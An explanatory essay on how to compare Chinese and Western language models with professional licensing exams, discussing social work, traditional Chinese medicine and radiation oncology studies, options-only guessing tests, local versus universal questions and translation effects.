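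The researchers chose the 2023 examination because its date was close to the end of the models' training data, so the models were less likely to have seen its questions. Many questions from the examination circulate online, but the researchers took theirs only from the guides published by the examination's question compilation group. The guides also included official explanations that the researchers could use to judge the models' reasoning.

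The intermediate examination has a third part, in which candidates apply social work principles to scenarios. Qi and colleagues left it out because it would have required a different research method. This simplified the scoring but narrowed what the test measures, since the scenarios are probably the part closest to practice.

The remaining 160 questions form two 80-question papers, each worth 100 points. On each paper, 60 questions are worth one point and have four options, one of which is correct. The other 20 are select-all-that-apply questions with five options, two to four of which are correct. Candidates earn two points for selecting all the correct options, or half a point per correct option if they miss some. If they select any wrong option, they score zero for that question.

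Suppose the correct options are A, C and D. A model that chooses A and C earns one point, and one that chooses all three earns two. Choosing A, B, C and D earns nothing. If A and C are certain and exactly one more option is correct, adding a guess raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. The prompt told every model to list only the options it was most certain of. This is sensible examination technique, but it makes the scores depend partly on how well each model follows instructions and estimates its own certainty.

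All prompts were in Chinese. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero to make the answers consistent. They ran the questions under three conditions. In the main one, each model had to answer every question, explain its choice briefly and rate its confidence. In another, it could skip questions it was unsure about. The last was the options-only test.

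### What the scores showed

When the models had to answer every question, the Chinese models had a median of 77.0 points on law and policy and the Western models had 70.3. On applied knowledge, the Western models had the higher median, 67.0 to 65.5. Only one of the 16 scores, DeepSeek's 59.5 on applied knowledge, was below the official pass mark of 60.

The Chinese lead in law came from two models, ERNIE (84) and Qwen (83). The Chinese median was 77, so the third-best Chinese model scored 71, slightly below Claude's 73. With only four models on each side, a different choice of models could have changed the gap considerably.

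Question format also affected the scores. On the law paper, ERNIE and Qwen earned more than 85% of the available points on single-answer questions but only about 75% on select-all-that-apply questions. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o did slightly better on select-all-that-apply questions than on single-answer ones. A law paper with only single-answer questions would have given ERNIE and Qwen a larger lead.

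*Quantifying construct validity* suggests a further check on results like these. Tests of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other things (discriminant validity). If both exam papers measure a single thing, knowledge of Chinese social work, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other. Yet Mistral was last on law and first on applied knowledge, while ERNIE was first on law and 18 points lower on applied knowledge. Across all eight models, the two rankings are practically uncorrelated.

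The two papers seem to measure different things, although eight models are too few to be sure and most of the applied-knowledge scores were close together. A benchmark should report their scores separately, because a combined score would give Chinese models a lead in "social work knowledge" that comes entirely from the law paper.

The option to skip changed little. Across both papers the models skipped only 15 of 1,280 questions, although they got about a third wrong when they had to answer. Qi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy on law rose from 61.2% (49 of 80) to 64.5% (49 of 76) once they left out the four questions it had skipped. The higher figure alone does not show that the model recognised the limits of its knowledge. To show that, the researchers would have to check whether it got those four questions wrong when it had to answer them.

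Mistral fell from first place on applied knowledge to joint last in this condition, but every model answered between 51 and 57 of the 80 questions correctly. The skip results also count only whole questions, without the partial credit in the main scores, which may explain some of the changes in rank.

### Answering without the question

Qi and colleagues simulated random guessing a million times and found that it would get between 13.8% and 26.3% of the answers right, with an average of 19.9%. All eight models did better than that in the options-only test. Claude and Qwen scored highest, each with 37.5%, or 60 of the 160 questions, compared with an average of about 32 for guessing. ERNIE followed with 36.9%.

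Three of the same researchers had earlier applied this test to an American examination run by the Association of Social Work Boards (ASWB). *Construct-Irrelevant Variance on the ASWB Clinical Social Work Licensing Exam* (2023) reports that ChatGPT chose correctly on 73.3% of 50 clinical questions that it could not see, averaged over three rounds. The researchers urged state regulators to suspend the examination's use for licensing until it was fixed. In a related paper, *Time to Move Beyond the ASWB Licensing Exams*, ChatGPT had scored only 64% on clinical practice questions that it could see. Together, the results suggest that the question text contributed little, but they don't prove that it lowered the score, because the two sets of questions were different.

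The American and Chinese percentages are not quite comparable. Chance is 25% on four-option questions but 19.9% on the Chinese papers, which include select-all-that-apply questions that are much harder to guess. One way to allow for this is to divide the score above chance by the largest possible score above chance. ChatGPT's result on the American examination becomes (73.3 − 25) / 75, or 64%, and the best result on the Chinese one becomes (37.5 − 19.9) / 80.1, or 22%. The Chinese examination still looks like a much better test, even though newer models took it.

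A test-taker who sees only the options, with the question hidden, can score above chance even when the options are well written. One of the published law questions asks who may witness a will. The options are a person with limited legal capacity, a beneficiary of the will, a creditor, and a doctor with no stake in the matter. A lawyer could use legal knowledge to guess the question and choose the doctor. A model could also recognise the options if the question was in its training data.

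Subtracting the options-only score from the main score would be a mistake, because the model may also know the answers to many of the questions it can guess. It is better to set aside the questions that several models get right from the options alone and compare the models on the rest. If one group still leads, clues in the options are unlikely to explain its lead. In the social work study, Claude and Qwen tied at the top, which at least gives no sign that such clues favoured one country's best models over the other's.

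### Wrong answers with valid reasoning

Qi and colleagues also examined whether the models' reasoning was valid. Their reviewers were bilingual social workers from mainland China, all with at least master's-level training in the field. For each model, the reviewers read the explanations for 30 randomly chosen correct answers and for every wrong one. They judged the reasoning valid if it matched the official guide or was otherwise professionally sound.

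Between 83.3% and 100% of the sampled correct answers had valid reasoning. More surprisingly, so did some of every model's wrong answers, from 16.4% for Moonshot to 45.0% for ERNIE. The researchers report 414 wrong answers in total, but their counts for the eight models add up to 427. Of these, 135 (about 32%) had valid reasoning.

The reviewers agreed on about 92% of the explanations for correct answers and 82% of those for wrong ones (0.85 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement on half of the cases). Since they disagreed on nearly a fifth of the wrong answers, the share of wrong answers with valid reasoning is quite uncertain.

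Many of the disputed answers involved situations where more than one professional response was defensible. A model might propose an intervention that followed international social work principles when the Chinese guide recommended another. The same problem exists in the United States. *Researchers examine social work exam with AI*, a news item from CLEAR, an association of licensing bodies, reports that Michigan researchers judged some of the AI's "incorrect" answers safer and more ethical than the official ones.

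Other mistakes are much less debatable. One question concerned a person with a taxable income of 200,000 yuan who donated 60,000 yuan. The deduction limit was 30% of taxable income, or exactly 60,000 yuan, so the whole donation was deductible, but the models gave widely different answers even when they quoted the law correctly. No model solved an inheritance problem spanning several generations. Several models from both countries favoured sons over daughters in their explanations, although Chinese law gives daughters equal rights.

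In one case, GPT-4o was the only one of the eight models to pick a love of the spotlight as a desirable quality in the leader of a community handicraft group. The researchers saw this as a Western view that conflicts with Chinese social values. An American social worker might defend the answer, but the examination tested Chinese practice.

Whether a well-reasoned answer that differs from the official key is an error depends on what the examination is meant to measure. If it stands in for knowledge of the approach that Chinese authorities prescribe, the answer is an error. If it stands in for the ability to reason as a social worker, the answer may deserve credit. And if trained Chinese social workers consider the answer sound, the key may be too narrow even for Chinese practice. Such an answer is much harder to defend on a question of law, such as who may witness a will, than on a question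 about how to lead a group.

The choice of marking rule affects how the two groups of models compare. The table estimates the share of the 160 questions that each group would get right under different rules. The estimates use the reviewers' counts, give no partial credit, and assume that each model's rate of flawed reasoning in the sample holds for all its correct answers.

| Marking rule | Chinese models (%) | Western models (%) | Chinese lead (points) |
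|---|---|---|---|
| Official key | 69 | 64 | 5 |
| Official key, plus wrong answers with valid reasoning | 79 | 76 | 3 |
| Valid reasoning only, whatever the key | 72 | 73 | −1 |

The Chinese models' lead disappears when correct answers count only if the reasoning behind them is sound, mainly because the reviewers found flaws behind 5 of DeepSeek's 30 sampled correct answers and 4 of ERNIE's. This estimate is rough, because each flawed explanation in a sample of 30 lowers a model's estimated total by three or four questions, so a few changed judgements could restore the lead. But the original lead is also fragile, since it depends on accepting every answer that matches the key, even when the model's reasoning was bad.

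### Choosing an examination

The choice should start from the claim the researcher wants to make. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the construct precisely, stating what it leaves out and measuring its parts separately. One of the examination's two papers can support a claim about "knowledge of Chinese social work law at the intermediate level", but the whole examination covers only part of the much broader "understanding of Chinese social work".

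The level of the examination should match the claim. *Test Performance of Artificial Intelligence in the Chinese Social Work Certification Examination* (2025) tested ChatGPT 4.0 and ERNIE Bot on the 2024 entry-level examination. That level has no law paper, so it could not have revealed the difference in performance on law that appeared at the intermediate level. If the claim is about ordinary practitioners, a specialist examination tests too much.

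An official examination with a public syllabus is usually better than a convenient collection of questions, because outsiders can check what it covers. The researcher should use a complete paper or draw a representative sample from it. Using only the questions that are easy to score changes the balance between subjects. If a whole part is missing, as with the social work scenarios, the researcher should narrow the claim to match.

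Human examinations also omit things that need testing in models. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that people can handle by hand. A model's score therefore does not predict how well it would do with larger numbers. Examiners also seldom repeat a question in different words, since a competent person would give the same answer, but a model may not. Researchers can add reworded versions to check whether its answers change.

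Before comparing models, a researcher should run the options-only test and ask several qualified people to review a sample of right and wrong answers. These checks take little work compared with preparing an examination. If models often answer correctly without seeing the question, or experts often reject the official answers, another examination may be a better proxy. The researcher should also look for evidence that more competent people score higher on the examination. Without such evidence, a score still measures how much of the syllabus a model has mastered, but its link to competence remains an assumption.

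### The Chinese certificate as a measure of the profession

Some of this evidence exists for social work in China. Li, Qin and Zhao used survey data on 5,965 social workers to test whether the certificate indicates professional competence. They used propensity score matching, which pairs people who have the certificate with people who lack it but are otherwise similar in the recorded data. They concluded that social workers who have passed the examination have a certain level of competence.

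This comparison was possible because people in China can work as social workers without the certificate, so it avoids the difficulty Kane described, that only those who pass may practise. But matching can account only for differences the survey recorded, and more motivated social workers may be more likely both to take the examination and to do good work. The result also concerns people rather than language models, so it supports the argument's second premise but does not test the third.

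Because the certificate is voluntary, many social workers may never have needed the knowledge the examination tests. This also limits how well the examination can represent professional knowledge. Qi and colleagues describe it as a consensus view of the essential knowledge for practice in China, but they also note that Chinese social work is closely aligned with government policy. The consensus may therefore be closer to the authorities' view than to that of social workers.

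Su and Chen's *The Pitfalls of Progress* (2026) is more critical. They analysed 37 policy documents, reports, guidelines and articles and interviewed two directors of the certification system. In preliminary findings, they report that the system gave the profession recognition and a standard route of entry, but was disconnected from practice and emphasised testing too much compared with practical training. They also found continuing concerns about the examinations' reliability and validity. Two interviews are weak evidence for judging a national system, and the documents show that concerns exist but do not measure how far the examination departs from practice.

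These criticisms are compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, because a certificate can indicate some competence and still cover practice poorly. The criticisms weaken the claim that a high-scoring model understands social work in China much more than the claim that it knows Chinese welfare law. Su and Chen recommend adding practice-based assessments to the certification system. A benchmark could do something similar by including the scenario part that the 2024 study left out and having Chinese practitioners mark the answers.

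## Universal questions, local questions and disputed answers

In the social work study, the Chinese models' lead came entirely from the exam paper on law and policy. But a single paper can mix universal and local questions. The law paper included an arithmetic exercise, and a paper on applied knowledge may contain questions that only a practitioner in China would answer as the key does. Researchers therefore have to classify each question to find out where a lead comes from.

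An item's cultural grounding is how its correct answer depends on a particular country or tradition. A simple test is to ask whether the official answer would still be right if the same question were asked in another country. The question is universal if the answer would be right everywhere, and local otherwise. Some questions name their country, as in "under Chinese law, who may witness a will?" Their answers are the same wherever they are asked, so the labeller should swap in another country's name before applying the test.

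### Four ways of being local

| Type | Example | What determines the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Which enzyme does aspirin inhibit? | Biology |
| National law | At what age may a woman marry? | Statute: 20 in China, 18 in most American states |
| Local facts | What is the likeliest cause of this patient's chronic cough? | How common each disease is |
| Professional guidelines | How should a doctor estimate this patient's risk of a fracture? | The recommendations of professional bodies |
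| Custom or values | Did the person in this story do something wrong? | What people in a society expect |

Questions that depend on local facts are easy to mistake for universal ones because they mention no law or institution. Suppose an American patient with a certain cough is four times as likely to have some other lung disease as to have tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is 13 times as common in China. If the other disease is equally common in both countries and the symptoms are the same, a Chinese patient with that cough has a 76% chance of having tuberculosis (odds of 13 to 4), compared with 20% for the American. The right answer to a question about the most likely diagnosis therefore differs between the two countries.

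Medical guidelines can differ between countries even when doctors have read the same research. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, give the example of osteoporosis. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, which estimates fracture risk from about 10 variables. German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 variables in addition to bone density, sex and age. Both are reasonable ways to identify patients who need treatment.

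Questions about custom can be hard to match with a foreign counterpart. One can ask about the marriage age in any country, but *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes concepts that have no equivalent in another culture, such as the Chinese *yuan*, roughly a destined bond between people. The Spanish *destino* (destiny) is not an adequate translation, so a Spanish version of a question about *yuan* would be a different question.

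### One patient, two correct doses

A question's type depends on what the candidate has to know. A question about how the kidneys remove a drug is universal, one about the highest dose a doctor may legally prescribe belongs under national law, and one about the recommended starting dose belongs under guidelines. Suppose one country's guideline starts patients on 20 milligrams of the drug and another's starts them on 40, and an exam question about the starting dose offers both as options. If the question names no country, both doses are correct, and a model that loses the mark may have followed the other guideline. The best fix is to name the country in the question or, if the researcher can't change the wording, in the instruction to the model.

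Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They took 82 topics that BMJ Best Practice, a British clinical reference work, covers in both a US and an International edition. They wrote 731 patient cases around points where the editions disagree, such as a diagnostic threshold, a first-choice drug or a dose limit. Each case had a US and an International version, each with its own marking criteria. Seven of Google's Gemini models followed the recommendations 11.1 percentage points more often on the US versions. When the researchers supplied the matching edition, the models' score on the International versions rose by 18.9 points to 77.0%, and the gap shrank to 5.4 points. When they supplied the wrong edition, scores fell below their starting level.

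About half of the gap therefore disappeared once the models had the local text, which suggests that they had lacked local knowledge more than medical ability. The result is limited because one of the seven models also did the grading. The International edition also draws on American, British, European and Oceanian guidelines, so the cases don't show how large the gap would be for China. Bergamaschi and colleagues also noticed that models might mention a 999 ambulance call, as a British doctor would, while still applying American thresholds, so local vocabulary in an answer is weak evidence of local knowledge.

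Models may also recognise a recommendation but fail to name the guideline it comes from. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested eight models on 32,155 recommendations, most of them from nine countries and regions, including mainland China. The models recognised the content of 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations in a conversation but named the right guideline for only 3.6% to 29.7%. Such a model may give another country's answer without indicating that it has done so.

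A different border case is a question that has the same answer everywhere but that hardly anyone outside one region could answer. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), a collection of over 220,000 examination questions in 91 languages, separates widely documented facts about a place, such as a major war, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as a folk custom. Four leading commercial models scored on average 14.5 points lower on the locally recorded facts. Both kinds are universal by the test of moving the question. However, grouping the locally recorded ones with questions of custom is safer when comparing Chinese and Western models, because the two groups of developers probably did not collect the same local sources.

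The marking criteria can also make a question local. Bui and colleagues cite a study of a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. When the researchers scored its answers with HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, its breastfeeding advice lost marks for leaving out US federal law. An Indian woman's question doesn't call for American law, so a labeller has to read the marking criteria as well as the question.

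### Who sorts the questions

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in total, and asked 200 annotators whether answering them correctly required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. At least three people reviewed each question, and it counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of them said it required the same type of knowledge. This gave 792 sensitive questions (28%) and 2,058 "agnostic" ones. The sensitive share was 68% in the humanities and about 5% in medicine.

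The 5% figure may be too low. The annotators marked none of the 50 questions on clinical knowledge as sensitive, yet Bergamaschi and colleagues found hundreds of points on which two editions of the same reference work disagree. People who look for references to cultures and places can easily miss a treatment threshold that a foreign doctor would dispute. A professional examination needs labellers who know the profession, preferably in both countries.

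*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark from local examinations instead of translating an American one. It has 197,243 questions from 1,926 examinations, in 44 languages and from 52 countries. The paper classifies 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, 18.8% as explicitly regional (law, regulations, clinical guidelines), 16.4% as cultural and 30.4% as implicitly regional. The implicitly regional group is a catch-all for subjects such as business, where the theory is common but practice may vary. The explicitly regional and cultural questions make up 35% of the benchmark, and the local share rises to 66% if the implicitly regional group is counted too.

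The 2024 labels apply to whole examinations, because labelling each question would have cost too much. An anatomy question on a medical licensing paper therefore has the same label as a question about prescription rules. In INCLUDE-2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled each question separately. A question can fit more than one description, so the model used the first that applied, in a fixed order: the answer depends on the country or its institutions, the question concerns universal knowledge, or the question concerns a well-documented fact about a place. It labelled the remaining questions as local knowledge recorded mainly in local sources.

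To check the labels, two people independently classified 100 of the questions without seeing the model's choices. They agreed on 76. Labellers who choose at random also agree sometimes, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With four categories and these labellers, chance agreement was about 26%, so kappa was (0.76 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5.5's agreement with the two people was 0.73, slightly higher than their agreement with each other, and it matched them on 68 of the 76 questions on which they were unanimous. That is good enough for averages over thousands of questions, but it leaves many individual labels in doubt. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models under test. In a comparison between countries, it would be wise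 to use a labelling model from each side and have professionals resolve their disagreements.

### When the labellers or the experts disagree

Majority voting gives every question a label but hides how close the vote was. In Global MMLU, annotators agreed unanimously on anatomy and disagreed most on a set of moral scenarios, which come with instructions to judge by "moral standards in the US". A careful benchmark designer would publish the votes, put closely contested questions in a separate group, and calculate scores with and without them.

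People may agree on the type of a question and still dispute its answer. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Chinese culture in *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models*. Two specialists in Chinese language and literature graded the short answers, and a third decided when they disagreed. One dispute concerned the "eight-legged essay" of the imperial examinations. Grok 4 gave roughly the expected answer but added that the first Ming emperor had promoted the form. One grader accepted this, the other considered the addition false, and the third agreed that it was false.

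When two graders disagree about a point of historical fact, a third can reasonably settle it. This works less well when qualified people disagree because their countries' practices differ, or because more than one response is defensible, as with the well-reasoned "wrong" answers in the social work study. The mark then depends on the third grader's training. It is better to state whose practice the question is about and to report questions that remain disputed separately.

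Professionals disagree even on whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it to the culture. Bui and colleagues put this question to 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. The anthropologists favoured adaptation, while the 170 medical professionals were divided. The Americans among them leaned slightly towards adaptation, but the Europeans did not. The survey included nobody from China.

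### What sorting does to the rankings

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models from 2024 on the whole MMLU sample, then separately on the agnostic and sensitive questions. Compared with the full ranking, the agnostic questions produced an average of 3.4 rank changes per language, and the sensitive questions produced 5.7. Chinese and Hindi were among the languages whose rankings changed most on the sensitive questions.

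Part of this contrast arises because the agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking is bound to resemble the full one. The imbalance does not explain everything, because rankings also moved more on the sensitive questions in a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind. Subject matter could also contribute, since more than half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and hardly any from science and mathematics. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B dropped three places on the sensitive questions in French, German and Spanish. It may have known less about the West, which most of those questions concern, or it may have been weaker in the humanities. Romanou and colleagues found in INCLUDE that small Qwen models are relatively strong in science and weaker in the humanities.

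On INCLUDE's 11,148 history questions, GPT-4o did better on world history than on regional history in every language except Telugu. Because both sets of questions cover history, this is better evidence of a gap in local knowledge than a comparison across subjects, although examiners may also ask for finer detail about their own country's past.

### Traditional Chinese medicine

Traditional Chinese medicine has its own theory of the body, diagnoses and literature. Questions about it are an extreme case of local knowledge because most of their answers hold only within the tradition. For example, a Western medical textbook does not cover which herbal formula suits a given "pattern" of symptoms, so it offers no competing answer.

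Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 38,279 questions for *TCMQA* from practice papers and past licensing examinations in this field. Each question has five options, and 6.2% have more than one correct answer. They tested 29 models with 0.27 to 14.8 billion parameters (a model's weights, whose number is a common measure of its size). The models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. For comparison, 101 licensed practitioners answered blocks of 150 questions. Three practitioners independently answered each of 4,801 questions, and their majority vote was correct on 64.9% of them.

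| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | All questions (%) | The practitioners' 4,801 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Alibaba | 14.8 | 78.0 | 86.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Alibaba | 7.6 | 75.0 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Alibaba | 1.5 | 60.8 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Google | 8.0 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Google | 12.2 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Allen Institute for AI | 7.3 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
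| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Alibaba | 0.6 | 24.0 | 23.9 |

Gemma-3-12B scored 39.6%, while Qwen2-1.5B, an eighth of its size, scored 60.8%. Nine models, all from the Qwen family, beat the practitioners' majority vote. Larger models did better within each family, but size predicted little across families. According to Huang and colleagues, the best explanation is that the successful families had trained on far more Chinese text.

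Two other results support an explanation based on training. Qwen2 scored higher than its successor Qwen2.5 at all three sizes that both offer, by 8.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters. The developer and the country were the same, so a difference in how Alibaba trained the models must explain the gap. Qwen's advantage is also evidently limited to some local knowledge about China and doesn't extend to local knowledge in general. On the poorly documented local facts in INCLUDE-2.0, averaged over 91 languages, Google's Gemma 4-31B scored 57.0% and the similarly sized Qwen3.5-27B scored 43.0%.

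This evidence is still indirect, because Huang and colleagues did not vary the training data or measure its composition. The Qwen models may have been trained on some of the examination questions themselves, or they may simply process Chinese better than Gemma and OLMo do. Qwen2.5-14B, which scored highest on the full set, had also converted the original documents into the test's format, though this probably gave it little advantage.

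The study shows even less about nationality. Its "nine families" come from only three developers, and Alibaba is the only Chinese one. It includes no models from DeepSeek, Baidu or Moonshot, so it can't separate what is typical of Chinese models from what is typical of Alibaba's. Coming from a Chinese developer did not ensure a high score, since eight of the 17 Qwen models scored below the practitioners and the weakest was close to guessing. The study also doesn't rule out that a Western developer could do as well with the same texts. Training a Gemma model further on Chinese medical literature would test this directly. All the models were small enough to run on local machines, so the results don't extend to the leading commercial models of either country.

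Outscoring the practitioners does not make a model a better practitioner. The practitioners spent a median of 23.5 seconds on each question. They scored lowest on regulation, with 50.9%, where the best model reached 87.9%. Their labelling screens used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong but not on the mainland. If some of them practise outside the mainland, its regulations would be foreign law to them. On diagnosis, which depends more on clinical reasoning, they scored 73.0% and the models' lead was much smaller. On 8.4% of questions, the practitioners were right and Qwen2-7B, the best model on the shared questions, was wrong.

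### The same two models with a different mix

Since models can differ so much by type of question, the proportions of the types can decide which one wins. Take two invented models and a Chinese examination. The Chinese model gets 82% of universal questions and 78% of local ones right. The Western model gets 90% of universal questions and 66% of local ones right. If s is the share of local questions, each model's total is

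total = (1 − s) × universal score + s × local score.

| Share of local questions | Chinese model (%) | Western model (%) | Chinese lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81.2 | 85.2 | −4 |
| 40% | 80.4 | 80.4 | 0 |
| 60% | 79.6 | 75.6 | 4 |

The models are the same in every row, and only the share of local questions changes. The Western model leads by 8 points on universal questions and trails by 12 on local ones, so the two tie when the local share is 8 / (8 + 12), or 40%. An examiner who adds a few questions on regulations can move the share past 40% without thinking about language models.

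The social work results follow a similar pattern. The Chinese models were 6.7 points ahead on law and 1.5 behind on applied knowledge, so the Western models would have led overall if law had made up less than about 18% of the marks.

A published comparison should therefore report how many questions of each type it contains, which country the local ones belong to, and each model's score on each type. Readers can then weight the scores to match their own use, which they cannot do with a single overall score. Each type also needs enough questions. If 20% of the questions in a 160-question test are local, there are only 32 of them, and a score of about 70% on those has a standard error of 8 points, two-thirds of the gap between the invented models. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 230 local questions.

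## Separating language from local knowledge

A local question on a Chinese licensing exam tests both knowledge of China's rules and the ability to read Chinese. A Western model that gets it wrong may not know the rule, or may know it but misread the question. A hospital can get around a language problem by translating its questions into English, but translation will not help a model that never learned the Chinese dosing guideline.

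Many comparisons change the language and the content at the same time. Bi and colleagues did so with their American and Chinese medical examinations. Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), in *AI Development and Innovation*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo led in English and Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4 led in Chinese. In the academic section of their test, the English questions came mostly from American school assessments, university tests and MMLU. The Chinese questions came from China's high school entrance examinations, university examinations and CMMLU. A model that is strong on the Chinese curriculum would lead on the Chinese questions even if it handled both languages equally well.

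### Changing one thing at a time

The crossed design has the same weakness, because the Chinese exam is in Chinese and the American exam is in English. Translating each exam into the other language gives four tests instead of two. The table continues the invented example in which the Chinese models led by 8 points on the Chinese exam and trailed by 4 on the American one.

| Chinese models' lead (points) | Chinese examination | American examination |
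|---|---|---|
| In Chinese | 8 | −1 |
| In English | 5 | −4 |

The lead falls by 12 points between the two original papers. Translating the Chinese paper into English accounts for 3 points, and moving from Chinese to American content accounts for 9. The home advantage is half of the fall, or 6 points, so 1.5 points come from language and 4.5 from content. Real results will rarely be this simple. If translation affects the lead more for one paper than for the other, the split depends on which paper the researcher translates, and the researcher should report both splits.

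A researcher who cannot run all four tests can translate one examination, which changes the language but keeps the content, or keep the language and change the country. *Place Matters* (2025) describes a simple way to do the second. The researchers wrote legal queries in English with a slot for the place, which they filled with Los Angeles, London or Sydney. They chose places whose laws are in English so that language would not interfere. In Chinese, the obvious comparison is between mainland China and Taiwan.

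### A Chinese oncology examination in two languages

The most useful translation experiment so far comes from radiation oncology, the treatment of cancer with radiation. In November 2025, Chinese researchers tested four models on practice questions for the national exam that radiation oncologists take to advance from resident to attending physician. Of the 562 questions, 388 stood alone, 102 shared a patient's case with other questions, and 72 shared a list of options. The researchers entered each question once, in a new session on the model's public web page, with web search, memory and other tools switched off.

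A senior radiation oncologist with 15 years' experience translated the questions into English, aiming to preserve their clinical meaning rather than translate word for word. A second senior oncologist checked the result. The translation kept the details of Chinese guidelines, so the English version still tested knowledge of Chinese practice.

| Model | Chinese (%) | English (%) | Change (points) | P value |
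|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Max | 86.30 | 83.27 | −3.03 | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.23 | 80.78 | −4.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.56 | 82.21 | −0.35 | 0.923 |
| GPT-5 | 75.09 | 76.16 | +1.07 | 0.655 |

If poor Chinese had been holding the Western models back, they should have scored higher in English. But GPT-5 answered only six more questions correctly in English, and Gemini answered two fewer. GPT-5 was still 7 points behind Qwen when both worked in English. The researchers concluded that local knowledge mattered more than fluency, which is convincing for GPT-5.

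The Chinese models' lead over the Western ones shrank by more than half when the questions were in English. In Chinese, the two Chinese models together gave 78 more correct answers than the two Western ones, a lead of 6.9 points. In English they gave 32 more, a lead of 2.8 points, and Gemini finished ahead of DeepSeek. The lead shrank almost entirely because the Chinese models did worse in English. Working in Chinese therefore seems to have helped the Chinese models, and it did not hurt the Western ones.

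That benefit could have several causes. The Chinese models may find it harder to use in English what they learned from Chinese textbooks, or they may have seen these practice questions in Chinese during training. The translation may also have made some questions harder for every model, in which case the Western models could have gained from English and lost about as much from the translation. Comparing the two groups' changes removes any harm the translation did to all models equally. The Western models rose by 0.4 points on average and the Chinese models fell by 3.7, so the Chinese wording helped the Chinese models by about 4 points relative to the Western ones. The researchers' regression hides this difference because it treated the developer's country and the language as separate effects, and so estimated one average effect of language for all four models.

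Many individual results also changed between languages, even though the totals were stable. Assuming the usual form of the test, the P values imply that Gemini was right in only one of the two languages on roughly 107 questions, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. For the other models, the number is between about 80 and 125. Some of these changes must be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. A second run in Chinese would have shown how many were.

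The versions also differed less than their labels suggest. Chinese oncologists write tumour stages, gene markers and many drug combinations in English, so the original already contained much of the vocabulary a Western model would rely on.

### What the errors show

Two oncologists divided the questions into 346 that tested recall of a fact, dose or guideline and 216 that required clinical reasoning. GPT-5 scored 71.4% on recall and 81.0% on reasoning. Qwen scored 85.3% and 88.0%, so its lead over GPT-5 was twice as large on recall. The researchers described this larger gap on recall as a pattern in "international models", but Gemini showed the opposite. It almost matched Qwen on recall, with 84.4%, but fell 8 points behind on reasoning, with 79.6%, so gaps in its knowledge of Chinese facts can hardly explain its deficit.

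Whether a question tests recall is a poor guide to whether it requires local knowledge. An anatomy question tests recall but has the same answer everywhere, while a long case may depend on a Chinese treatment guideline. Sorting the questions into local and universal ones would have tested the researchers' explanation more directly.

Their main evidence for that explanation is an analysis of GPT-5's mistakes. GPT-5 got 140 questions wrong in Chinese. The researchers left out 64 because the model gave no explanation or an ambiguous one, and two oncologists classified the other 76.

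| Type of error | Number | Share of 76 classified (%) | Share of all 140 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western statistics in place of Chinese ones | 16 | 21.1 | 11.4 |
| Treatment standards that differ from China's | 33 | 43.4 | 23.6 |
| Factual or logical mistakes | 27 | 35.5 | 19.3 |
| Not classified | 64 | – | 45.7 |

The first two types add up to 49 errors, and the researchers report that 64.5% of the errors they classified came from conflicts between international and Chinese standards. If the 64 omitted errors were included, the share could be anywhere from 35%, if none of them were conflicts, to 81%, if all of them were. The omitted errors may well differ from the rest, because a model can usually name a foreign guideline it has learned but has less to explain when it is guessing.

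Some of the classifications are also open to question. The example of a statistical conflict is persuasive. GPT-5 used American figures to put head and neck tumours at under 5% of cancers, while the answer key gave 5 to 10%. The example of a treatment conflict is weaker. For early-stage seminoma, a testicular cancer, GPT-5 recommended a radiation dose of 40 to 45 gray, while the Chinese standard was 20 to 30. According to the researchers, GPT-5's dose came from protocols for high-risk patients or for treatment after a relapse. The error may therefore come from confusing types of patient rather than from following another country's standard.

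Even so, if GPT-5 had answered these 49 questions correctly, it would have scored 83.8%, closing most of its gap with Qwen. This calculation is generous to GPT-5 because it leaves Qwen's 77 errors uncorrected. Nobody classified those errors, and some may also have been conflicts with Chinese standards, so an error analysis needs to cover both models to explain the gap between them.

The researchers also instructed every model to answer as a radiation oncologist preparing for the Chinese examination and to follow Chinese guidelines, so the prompt made clear which country's standards applied. GPT-5 either lacked knowledge of the Chinese standard or failed to apply it when told to. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell which without a neutral prompt for comparison.

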